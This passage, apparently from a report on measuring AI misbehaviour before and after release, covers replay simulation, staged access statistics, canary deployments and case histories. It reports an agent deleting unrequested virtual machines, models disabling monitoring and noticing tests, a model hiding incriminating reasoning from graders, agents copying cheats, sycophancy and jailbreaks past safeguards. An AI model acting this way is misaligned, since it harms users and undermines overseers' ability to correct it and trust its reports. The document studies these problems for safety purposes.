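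This is encouraging for the method, because errors in the simulated environment are easier to fix than errors caused by changes in user traffic. A developer can also check the environment before release by replaying the old model's conversations with that same model and comparing the results with what actually happened. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, includes this check. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Changes in traffic, however, can be measured only once people are using the new model. The successive GPT-5 models were also fairly similar to one another, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work as well after a jump in capabilities.

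### Simulating the tools

An agent's next turn can involve hundreds of actions, such as reading files, running programs and sending requests over a network. Letting an unreleased model take those actions on live systems would risk the harm that the test is meant to forecast. An OpenAI employee authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it cleared out three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work.

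Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the response to each action. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model had a record of the original task, including any errors, as well as a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

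They then showed a third model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. Without the extra material, it picked the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time. With all of it, this rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving both the simulation and the judge, so a different judge might do better. In the GPT-5.6 system card, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the figure was 42 per cent.

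Realistic tool responses matter only if they lead to realistic behaviour. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with the same model, its rates of misbehaviour roughly matched those in real use. According to the GPT-5.6 card, the simulation forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often do things a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its staff used the model.

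That is encouraging for forecasting how agents behave inside OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence about how they behave for customers, whose files and instructions differ. The original record also becomes less useful when the new model acts differently from the old one, and those are often the cases a developer most wants to know about.

### Whether a replay looks like a test

OpenAI has acknowledged that models' awareness of being tested has already affected alignment evaluation results. To check whether replay avoids this, Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was real use or a test. They also searched the reasoning behind GPT-5.2's replies for remarks about its alignment being tested and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade it.

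| Measure | Real use | Simulated | Ordinary evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that GPT-5.2 called a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning that mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment evaluations only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

Format explains part of the gap in the first row. An exam question or a request for a file called solution.py gives a test away. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests mostly came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork. But developers do use tests with these giveaways, and replay avoids them without anyone having to make the tests look more realistic.

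The trigger in Srivastava's theorem is here the model's belief that a situation is real. Replay makes this trigger about as common in testing as in use, so the theorem's worst case no longer applies to ordinary chat. It may still apply to rare, high-stakes situations, because a random sample contains few of them.

Mentions of testing were less common in the simulation than in real use, which is a little odd. One commenter in the forum discussion of the study attributed this to tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last looked at it. Models' mentions of testing remain a problem outside replay. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16 per cent of samples, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5, Forkast reported. The fall could mean that the newer model notices tests less, or only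 that it mentions them less.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only developers hold recent private conversations, so outsiders can't run the replay themselves to check a developer's claim that some rate was impossible to measure before release. WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, may be a partial substitute. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

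Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with three GPT-5 models. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given way 63.9 per cent of the time, which is better than guessing but not a strong basis for a release decision. When graders could not see the models' reasoning, as outside evaluators could not, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

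In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that GPT-5.1 also engaged in calculator hacking on WildChat, at about the rate seen in real use, even though the conversations were two or three years old. A fault that comes mainly from a model's training can apparently appear in almost any large collection of ordinary requests.

WildChat works much less well for behaviour that depends on tools or long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll measured errors about 37 times larger for the six categories most connected with such work than for the others. About two thirds of the conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3 per cent contained only a greeting. An outsider could use WildChat to challenge a developer's claim about harassment in chat, but would have little evidence to challenge one about an agent that manages a company's servers.

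### What replay cannot reach

Replay regenerates a single reply, so it misses the gradual changes that come as users and a new model adapt to each other. It also leaves out how users would respond to that reply. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to use such responses to find misbehaviour that nobody listed in advance, but this method can't be used when the conversation ends before users respond.

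The split of errors between changed traffic and the environment gives some idea of how much users' adaptation mattered for GPT-5.4. The conversations behind $r(X \to X)$ came from people who were already reacting to the new model, so the effect of their reactions counts as changed traffic, which never caused an error of more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for encouraging emotional dependence, which one might expect to grow over long exchanges, was too low by a factor of three. Users' reactions may explain part of that error, but the environment must explain some too. All these conversations took place within three weeks of release, which is too soon to see a habit that takes months to form.

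New abilities create uses for which there are no old conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that in September 2026 the company introduced dots, always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra. Past chats are of little help in predicting what people will leave such an agent to do overnight. OpenAI's experience with its long-running models also suggests that some tests can be built only after failures appear in use. After pausing staff use of the model that evaded a scanner, OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had seen, and noted that a useful test should match real tasks in length.

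Rarity is the other limit. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards. This could allow simulations to measure much rarer behaviour when a developer can already describe the danger, but it would help much less with dangers that nobody has thought of.

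In a simulation of more than 54,000 Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of this improvement is probably real, because OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra is better aligned. But the graders for misaligned behaviour read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the improvement could therefore come from misbehaviour that the graders no longer detect. If so, the same graders would miss it in real conversations, and the forecast and the rate measured after release would agree but both be too low.

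### Scoring the forecast after release

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that graders would find a breach of its harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies. Unlike a score on a set of difficult prompts, this forecast can turn out to be wrong. The fifth step tests it by running the same graders on real conversations. This is a real test only if the developer cannot adjust the forecast or the measurement after seeing the result.

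The GPT-5.4 study shows why such a record is useful. Williams and colleagues publicly filed their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release, along with the scoring rule and the dates on which they would measure the outcome. After release they made the simulation more realistic, filed new forecasts on 20 April, and first looked at the outcomes the next day. The main forecasts were therefore made after release but before they had seen the results. The March forecasts did not beat a prediction of "no change" (p = 0.64).

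Two mistakes then came to light, both of which had favoured the simulation. The researchers had made the older tests look less accurate than they were, and they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. With the corrections, the simulation's record against Challenging Prompts fell from 8 wins out of 9 to 6 out of 9, and the researchers no longer treat that result as confirmation of their hypothesis. Readers can tell how much the corrections changed only by consulting the registered version.

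OpenAI has not yet managed to check its forecasts against what happened for every release. It also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but then changed its simulation so much that it could not make a fair comparison, as it acknowledged in the GPT-5.6 card. It promised to prioritize such comparisons. Keeping the old graders and running them on the new model's conversations would probably be enough, and would take few resources compared with the simulation. Only OpenAI has the conversations, so outsiders still depend on it to publish the result.

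## Staged access and what each stage can show

Developers can first test a forecast like OpenAI's 8.6 harassment breaches per 100,000 replies when a small group starts using the model, while they can still keep it from everyone else. Developers widen access in stages for several reasons, and some, such as giving defenders a head start on a model that is good at hacking or checking that the servers can handle the load, don't require measuring the model's behaviour.

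A stage that is meant to produce evidence has to work as an experiment. It needs a known population (who has the model), a duration (how long they have it) and an exposure (how much they use it, counted in conversations, tasks or user-weeks). Before the stage starts, the developer should also work out what it could conclude if nothing went wrong.

### What a clean stage rules out

Suppose a model fails in a share $p$ of conversations, and that each conversation is independent of the others. The chance that $n$ conversations pass without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A developer that has seen no failures can reject any value of $p$ that would have given such a clean run less than a 5 per cent chance. The smallest value it can reject satisfies

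$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If $n$ independent conversations produce no failures, the failure rate is below about $3/n$, with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The earlier figure of 1 in 17,000 comes from applying it to 50,000 clean tasks.

Take a service with 10 million conversations a day. A stage with 1 per cent of its traffic collects 100,000 a day.

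| Failure rate to exclude | Clean conversations needed | Time at 1% of traffic | Time at full traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 day | 14 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 30 days | 7 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 300 days | 3 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 82 years | 300 days |

The rate in the first row is close to the detection limit of Williams and colleagues' replay method, so one day of a small stage adds little precision to a good simulation, although the stage's users are at least reacting to the new model. After six days without seeing the behavior, the stage rules out rates of 1 in 200,000 or higher. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to work below that rate, so from then on the stage can measure rates that replay can't.

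The 300 days in the third row are a serious problem because developers often replace a model sooner than that. Expanding the stage to ten per cent of traffic would cut the time to 30 days, but any fault in the model would then affect ten times as many people each day.

Requiring a stage to finish with no failures also stops many models that are good enough. If the true failure rate is a third of the rate the developer wants to exclude, the developer should expect one failure during the stage, and the chance of seeing none is only 37 per cent. The developer could decide beforehand to tolerate one failure, but the bound then rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the stage has to last more than 50 per cent longer. If the grader misses half of all failures, the developer needs twice as many conversations to exclude the same rate.

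Staged release gives quicker estimates of failure rates when the failures are fairly common. At 8.6 breaches per 100,000, and counting one reply per conversation, the 1 per cent stage would produce about 60 breaches in a week. That is enough to estimate the rate to within about 25 per cent either way, and so to tell whether the forecast was wrong by a factor of two.

### Failures that nobody can afford to count

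If the true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10 million, a developer should expect three failures in the 30 million conversations needed to exclude that rate. The expected number is three for every row of the table, because $n$ is always three divided by the rate. Three failures are tolerable if each is an invented tool result, but not if each is a successful attack on a power grid that the model helped with. Developers therefore can't use this method to show that catastrophic failures are rare enough.

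The timing makes things worse. Suppose a developer begins with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value as equally likely. After $n$ clean conversations, the chance of getting through another $m$ without a failure is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

When $m$ equals $n$, this is about one half. After 300 days without a failure at 1 per cent of traffic, such a developer should give even odds that the first failure will arrive within three days of opening the model to everyone. Real developers know more about their models, and earlier evidence can improve the odds, but ten months without an incident at the small stage is, on its own, less reassuring than it sounds.

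Software engineers reached this limit decades ago. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined how anyone could demonstrate that software meets the most extreme reliability requirements. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that the immediate trigger was a requirement that some safety-critical systems fail with a probability below one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need more than three centuries.

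Littlewood and Strigini also considered alternatives to operating a system for a long time. Engineers can extrapolate from how failures become rarer as they fix faults, mathematically model how a system's parts fail, or argue from good engineering practice. Each method has its own limits. Combining them raises the reliability that engineers can validate, but not enough to solve the problem.

The rate of a catastrophe too rare to measure directly can be estimated by multiplying the rates of two more common events, provided the two are independent. Suppose a model attempts something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, and a monitor misses one such attempt in 1,000. If the two are independent, a disaster gets through once in 100 million tasks. But the only direct way to check independence is to watch for attempts that the monitor misses, which takes about as much operation as measuring the disasters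 themselves. Independence is also a poor assumption for a model that knows about the monitor, because the attempts it disguises well are more likely to get through than the ones it makes openly.

AI developers have one advantage over the engineers of 1993. A popular chatbot handles more conversations in a week than most aircraft have flight hours in their working lives, so developers can measure much lower failure rates. But these data still fall far short of what is needed for the worst outcomes. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues has a yearly limit of one in ten million, which would take 30 million years of incident-free operation to establish. A developer claiming to meet such a limit has to rely on other evidence, and should say so instead of citing a first month without incidents.

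### Early users who are not the public

The rule of three applies only to the people who took part in the stage. The public failure rate is an average over groups of users, weighted by how much each group uses the model. If teenagers account for 5 per cent of public use and none of the early use, an absence of failures in early use is still consistent with a public failure rate of up to 5 per cent. More early use by the same kinds of people does not lower that figure.

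For a partner stage, a developer typically picks organisations that it knows, that have security staff, and that have some reason to cooperate. These partners probably write better instructions than the average customer and check the output more carefully. They are also the least likely to misuse the model, which is why the developer chose them, so a partner stage can show almost nothing about the rate of misuse. It can show how the model behaves on demanding professional work, and skilled partners may find problems that ordinary users would never notice or report.

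In 2022 Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford University proposed that a review board, rather than the developer, decide which outside researchers get access to a new model. A neutral board could correct one bias, the developer's temptation to choose friendly testers. It could also require a wide range of users, such as a school, a small accountancy firm and a charity that runs a helpline.

For measuring a rate, though, a random sample of the public is better than testers chosen by any board, because it includes groups the board would not have thought of. A board is most useful when a model is too dangerous to give to random members of the public, but it then has to vet people, which brings back much of the selection it was meant to remove. A board could sensibly pick the vetted testers who look for serious problems, and the developer could use a random sample to measure rates once it has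 judged the model safe enough for ordinary users.

### Conversations and user-weeks

Some effects take time to appear, even when a stage has many users. Suppose each user of the example service has two conversations a day. The 1 per cent stage then has 50,000 users and collects 1.4 million conversations in two weeks. If the model encourages a kind of dependence that appears after eight weeks of use, the stage will miss it, because nobody has used the model for that long.

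Counting exposure in user-weeks is better, but the total can also be misleading. Those two weeks amount to 100,000 user-weeks. At full traffic, 5 million people would reach the same total in less than three and a half hours, before anyone had used the model for a day. For slow effects, the developer has to report how many people have used the model for at least as long as the effect takes to appear. It also has to keep the same people on the new model. If it instead sends a random 1 per cent of conversations to the new model, someone with 60 conversations a month will use it less than once a month on average.

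A stage with 50,000 users could answer some questions about slow effects if it lasted long enough. It has more than enough people to detect the one-point shift in political opinion discussed earlier, provided the developer also ran the surveys and kept a comparison group on the old model.

Users who leave can also distort the failure rate per conversation. Someone whom the model upsets in the first week may stop using it after a handful of conversations, while a contented user contributes hundreds. The rate can therefore look low, and even fall, while the share of people who have had a bad experience rises.

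### Failures that cluster

The rule of three assumes that conversations are independent. They rarely are, because one person tends to ask similar things in similar ways, and a company sends thousands of tasks with the same instructions.

A standard correction divides the number of conversations by $1 + (k-1)\rho$, where $k$ is the number of conversations per user and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations with the same user. With 20 conversations per user and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so 100,000 conversations provide about as much information as 34,000 independent ones. If no failures occur, the test rules out failure rates above roughly 9 in 100,000, rather than above 3 in 100,000.

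Suppose 20 companies each run a million tasks in a preview without a failure. If the tasks were independent, the developer could rule out a failure rate above 1.5 in 10 million. In the worst case, though, the failure depends entirely on how a customer has configured the model. The preview has then tested only 20 configurations, and up to 14 per cent of future customers could still have a dangerous one.

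Something like this may have happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. After its public launch, several people who used it for regular work reported that it had deleted files without permission, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77*. An OpenAI employee replied that such incidents were very rare and resulted from unsafe configurations. Both claims can be true, but the incidents may still be common among customers with unsafe configurations. If one customer in 50 had such a configuration, a preview with 20 randomly chosen customers would have had a two-in-three chance of including none of them. Carefully chosen partners would probably have been even less likely to have one.

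A developer can reduce this problem by recruiting more customers for a stage and letting each do less. It should also report the number of separate users and configurations next to the number of conversations, since the smaller number may set the bound.

### The restricted previews of 2026

OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June 2026 and to the public on 9 July. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* says OpenAI limited the preview at the US government's request, reportedly because of the model's cybersecurity abilities. *GPT-5.6 arrives, but only for approved partners* reports that the partners had to pass government vetting and that OpenAI said such restrictions should not become standard practice. The preview could show what vetted organisations ran into during 13 days of use. That was long enough to notice a common failure in professional work but too short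 to detect slow effects, and the group was unsuitable for estimating anything about the general public.

A bad result could have stopped the next stage. *GPT-5.6 will see a wider release this week* reports that the Department of Commerce approved the public launch only after further safety testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing centre. But the evidence behind that approval seems to have come mainly from testers. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had found universal jailbreaks (prompts that reliably get round a model's safeguards) for cyber tasks within hours, and OpenAI says it dealt with them before the public release. The preview may have been worthwhile because it gave the testers time, but in that case the partners' use of the model added little to the evidence for the decision.

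Anthropic's releases that month show a different weakness. On 9 June, it released Fable 5 to the public while trusted organisations continued to use Claude Mythos, the version of the model without safeguards. Three days later, the US government barred non-US citizens from using either model. Anthropic could not tell citizens from other users, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. The government reportedly acted because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let Fable search for software vulnerabilities, which the safeguards were supposed to prevent. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave no more help with malicious activity than other public models did.

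Each stage of access provides evidence only about the combination of model and safeguards that its users had. The trusted organisations used Mythos, which had no safeguards to get round, so they could not have discovered the jailbreak, or any other failure of Fable's safeguards, however many tasks they ran. Their use could still reveal a good deal about the model's abilities and some of its tendencies.

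Jailbreaks also violate the rule of three's assumption that the failure rate is steady. A jailbreak's rate can be close to zero until somebody finds it and posts it online, and then thousands of people may use it the same day. A stage with no observed jailbreaks therefore shows at most that nobody in it has found one yet. Paying skilled people to look for jailbreaks is a much better use of the time than waiting for early users to come across one.

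GPT-6 Astra's release in September left even less room for evidence from its first users. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave the model to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and announced at the same time that subscribers and outside developers would get it "in the coming days". OpenAI had in effect already decided on the wider release, though a disaster in those few days would presumably have delayed it. A stage that lasts days can catch only failures that are frequent and obvious. The more important pause came before any outsider had the model, when OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests after determining that Astra's cyber abilities could reach the highest level in its framework.

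### Waiting periods before internal use

Staff use before release is also a stage, and possibly the most dangerous one if employees use a model to build its successor. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that internal use could pose unacceptable risks of misuse or misalignment. It therefore wanted companies to address risk throughout development, not mainly at public launch. In late 2026, several people proposed making companies wait before they use a new model internally.

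annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, would have the law set a minimum test period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. During training, the developer would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint it might want to use. A checkpoint is a saved version of the model, and a hash is a short fingerprint of its exact weights. No one in the company could then use that checkpoint for anything except safety testing until the period had passed. Training could continue meanwhile. annawang decided against blocking it, partly because a developer would then have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to respond to a specific incident.

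The hash is a good idea because it prevents a developer from testing one version and using another. It covers only the weights, though, so the developer would still have to record the safeguards separately. The waiting period allows more pre-release evaluation but no exposure to real work, which the rule forbids. annawang expects the period will need to be longer as models improve, because problems involving swarms of agents, long tasks or memory are harder to bring out in a short time.

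A fixed waiting period also doesn't require the model to pass any tests. Under a waiting rule alone, if the tests go badly on day nine of ten, the company can still use the model on day eleven. annawang mentions a possible variant in which the wait lasts until the developer meets some condition. Tying the end of the wait to a result would make the rule a stronger safety measure, but lawmakers would then have to agree on the result, which is much harder than agreeing on a number of days.

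Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making models more capable, for reasons its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). If staff can use the model for other work in the meantime, the wait could still expose it to many real tasks. For example, if 3,000 employees each gave it 20 tasks a day, the total would be 840,000 tasks. If none went wrong, that would be enough to exclude a failure rate of about 1 in 280,000, though the evidence would be somewhat weaker than this figure suggests because the employees all work at the same company on much the same code.

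Whether a bad result would extend the 14 days depends on Anthropic, but its recent conduct suggests that it might. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei wrote that the company had delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not yet good enough. In both cases it stopped before the next stage because of something it had found, and the delays cost it money. It didn't need a fixed waiting period to do this, but someone inside the company had to be willing to act on the finding.

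Amodei also proposes a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve future ones. A government agency could extend it. The main purpose is to slow AI development. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) projects that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that the effect is limited because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly behind.

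These forecasts are about speed, and a wait that does little to slow research could still be used for a good experiment. Sixty days, unlike 14, would be just long enough for an eight-week study of long-running use. But a company would learn nothing from the wait unless someone ran the study, and it could comply with the law by leaving the model untouched on a server for 60 days.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no company use a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. That is long enough for many slow effects to appear, and at full traffic the example service would handle 900 million conversations in that time, enough to exclude a rate of about 1 in 300 million. Patel argues that a model whose alignment and monitoring are too weak for the public is even less fit to build the next model.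 A week earlier, Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, had proposed that companies use only publicly released models for internal research. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns in its subtitle against holding models back from the public unless development and internal use slow down too.

The argument about consistency seems right, since it would be odd to trust a model with its successor's training data but not with a stranger's tax return. However, the rule would provide weaker evidence than 900 million conversations would suggest. Patel allows that the public version might sensibly refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals cannot use it to catch up. Public use would then include almost none of the work that the rule is meant to make safe. The 90 days of public use could reveal a general habit, such as lying about finished work, and a model with that habit should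 not be training anything. But the company would learn very little about how thousands of agents behave when they rewrite its training code. To learn that, it would still need a closely watched internal stage that starts small, with people who could stop it.

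## Canary deployments and the choice of what to compare

A staged preview gives a developer a failure rate for the new model, but the developer often also needs to know whether that model is worse than the one it would replace. Software engineers make this kind of comparison with a canary deployment, in which they send a small share of live traffic to the new version while the old version handles the rest. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground because dangerous gas affected the birds sooner than people.

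### How engineers run a canary

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guidance on running large services, calls the part of the service that gets the change the canary and the rest the control. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Engineers pick a small share of users or requests at random and route it to the new version.
2. They keep a control group on the old version over the same hours.
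3. They choose a few measures beforehand, such as the share of requests that fail, and decide how large a difference they will accept.
4. They wait until both groups have handled a representative mix of work.
5. If the canary did no worse, they widen it and repeat the comparison. If it did worse, they send its traffic back to the old version.

In Google's worked example, a new version that fails 20 per cent of requests gets 5 per cent of the traffic, so only 1 per cent of all requests fail. This limits the damage, but it also hides the fault from anyone who monitors the service as a whole, since 1 per cent may look like ordinary noise. Engineers therefore have to record results separately for each version. According to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*, the navigation company Waze estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users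 would notice.

A chatbot's developer can assign either individual messages or users to the new version, and the choice affects the comparison. Google warns that a canary's response can change a user's next request, which may then go to the control. A memory feature makes this worse, because the old model would read what the new one had stored. Assigning each user to one version avoids that, and where colleagues share files, the developer should probably assign each company to one version. Vaid's agents copied cheats from a shared record, so if copies of the new model left cheats in such a record, copies of the old model might imitate them. Both models' cheating rates would then rise, and the comparison would show little. Google recommends checking absolute limits as well, because both groups can get worse together.

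### Before and after, or side by side

The obvious alternative is to switch everybody at once and compare this month with last month. Suppose a developer does this at the end of April, and flattery turns out to be more common in May. Write $f$ for the rate of flattery. Then

$$f_{\text{new}}(\text{May}) - f_{\text{old}}(\text{Apr}) = \left[f_{\text{new}}(\text{May}) - f_{\text{old}}(\text{May})\right] + \left[f_{\text{old}}(\text{May}) - f_{\text{old}}(\text{Apr})\right].$$

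The first bracket is the effect of the new model. The second is the change that would have happened anyway, perhaps because students finished their exams and more people asked for opinions on their poems. Once everybody has switched, the developer can't observe $f_{\text{old}}(\text{May})$ and so can't separate the two. If a control group stays on the old model, the developer can measure that value directly.

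Google calls before-and-after evaluation risky for this reason, using the example of engineers who release a change on Monday and compare its results with the weekend's. The problem is probably worse for chatbots, because misbehaviour rates in Williams and colleagues' study drifted so much while a single model was in use. A developer that has already switched everybody to the new model can replay May's conversations through the old one to estimate the missing rate, but the users in those conversations were reacting to the new model.

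A comparison takes more data than a simple bound on a failure rate. If the true rates are $p_1$ for the old model and $p_2$ for the new one, and the two groups are of equal size, each needs about

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

independent conversations. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none. For the example service with 10 million conversations a day and a canary of 1 per cent:

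| Rate with the old model | Rate with the new model | Conversations in each group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 | 4 in 100 | 1,100 | 16 minutes |
| 2 in 100 | 2.2 in 100 | 81,000 | 19 hours |
| 10 in 100,000 | 20 in 100,000 | 235,000 | 2.4 days |
| 10 in 100,000 | 11 in 100,000 | 16.5 million | 165 days |

A canary is therefore very good at detecting changes in common behaviour, such as flattery, but poor at detecting small changes in rare behaviour. Using everyone on the old model as the control would cut the last figure to about 87 days, though the developer would have to grade far more conversations. These times assume that the developer checks the results only once, at the end. Checking every day and stopping at the first bad result would produce more false alarms.

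### What an automatic pass means

Large companies release software too often for a person to judge every canary. *Introducing Kayenta*, by Kaul and Phillips, describes Kayenta, a program that Google and Netflix developed to do this automatically. A team might send 1 per cent of its traffic to the canary and also start fresh copies of the old version as a baseline, because servers that have just started behave differently from ones that have run for weeks. Kayenta compares the two on each measure and computes a score from 0 to 100. Depending on the team's settings, the release continues if the score is high, goes to a person for review if it is middling, and is rolled back if it is low.

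Spinnaker is the release tool that Kayenta plugs into, and its documentation page *How canary judgment works* gives Kayenta's default rules. Kayenta flags a measure only if a statistical test finds, with 98 per cent confidence, a difference outside a small tolerance band, and the difference also exceeds a size that the team has set. The score is a weighted average of the share of measures that passed in each group. A team can mark a measure as critical, so that a bad enough result on it sets the score to zero. Without that setting, a chatbot that had become faster, cheaper and more flattering might still score well.

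A pass means only that Kayenta detected no significant difference. In one of Spinnaker's examples, response times rise by 23 per cent against a limit of 20 per cent, and the canary passes because the data are noisy. That may be tolerable for response times, but a developer making a safety claim should have to show that the new version is no less safe, and under this test the developer can pass more easily by collecting less data.

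Suppose after one day the old model has 10 failures in 100,000 conversations and the new one has 12. The difference is far from statistically significant. But its standard error is about 4.7, so the new rate could plausibly be higher by almost 10 in 100,000, nearly double the old one. A developer that has promised not to make things worse should set the largest increase it would accept, and pass the canary only if the upper end of the plausible range is below that limit. Medical statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. A canary that is too small fails this test, which puts the burden of proof back on the developer.

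A canary can also score well when measures are missing. By default, Kayenta leaves measures that have no data out of the score, and it scores a group as 100 if none of its measures have data. The canary fails automatically only if at least half of all the measures lack data. Teams can require data for the measures they list, but no setting covers measures they didn't think to list.

### CrowdStrike's unstaged update

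In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update without a canary. Its Falcon software runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of attack. CrowdStrike staged new versions of the program, giving them to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not stage the small files of detection rules it sent out between versions, as CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains.

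At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rules file that crashed Windows, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then the file had affected about 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. The rules could refer to 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Tests and earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never read it. The new file required a particular value, so the program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the file because it was also built for 21 inputs.

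CrowdStrike had relied on a stress test in March, on its checker, and on four earlier files of the same type that had worked. Those four files were no evidence about the fifth, because none of them had used the 21st input. A canary would have revealed the fault within minutes, because crashed computers stop reporting to CrowdStrike, and a canary with 1 per cent of the affected machines would have crashed about 85,000 of them. CrowdStrike withdrew the file quickly, but this did not fix computers that had already crashed, and the company took until 29 July to report about 99 per cent of its Windows installations back online. It has since added canaries and staged rollouts for these files, and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

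Staging would not have helped if the file had caused a crash only under conditions that never arose in the canary. Something similar happened at Google Cloud in 2025. According to the outage report that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes, the company released a change region by region, but the faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, which nobody made during the rollout. A region-by-region release tests only the code that runs during it, so the fault surfaced later, as errors for customers of several products.

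### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran a small live test before it released an update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic, and the result helped persuade it to go ahead. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this decision in unusual detail.

In the last stage of training, the model writes replies, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

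The update then went through OpenAI's usual review. Results were generally good in offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts and no live users. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users. In the A/B test, which gives two versions to different groups of users, the small number of people with the new version seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Several were concerned mainly about its tone and style, and nobody had explicitly asked them to look for flattery. OpenAI had no release test for flattery either, although its staff had discussed the risk and its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because the offline and A/B results were good.

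OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It monitored use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model was praising people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

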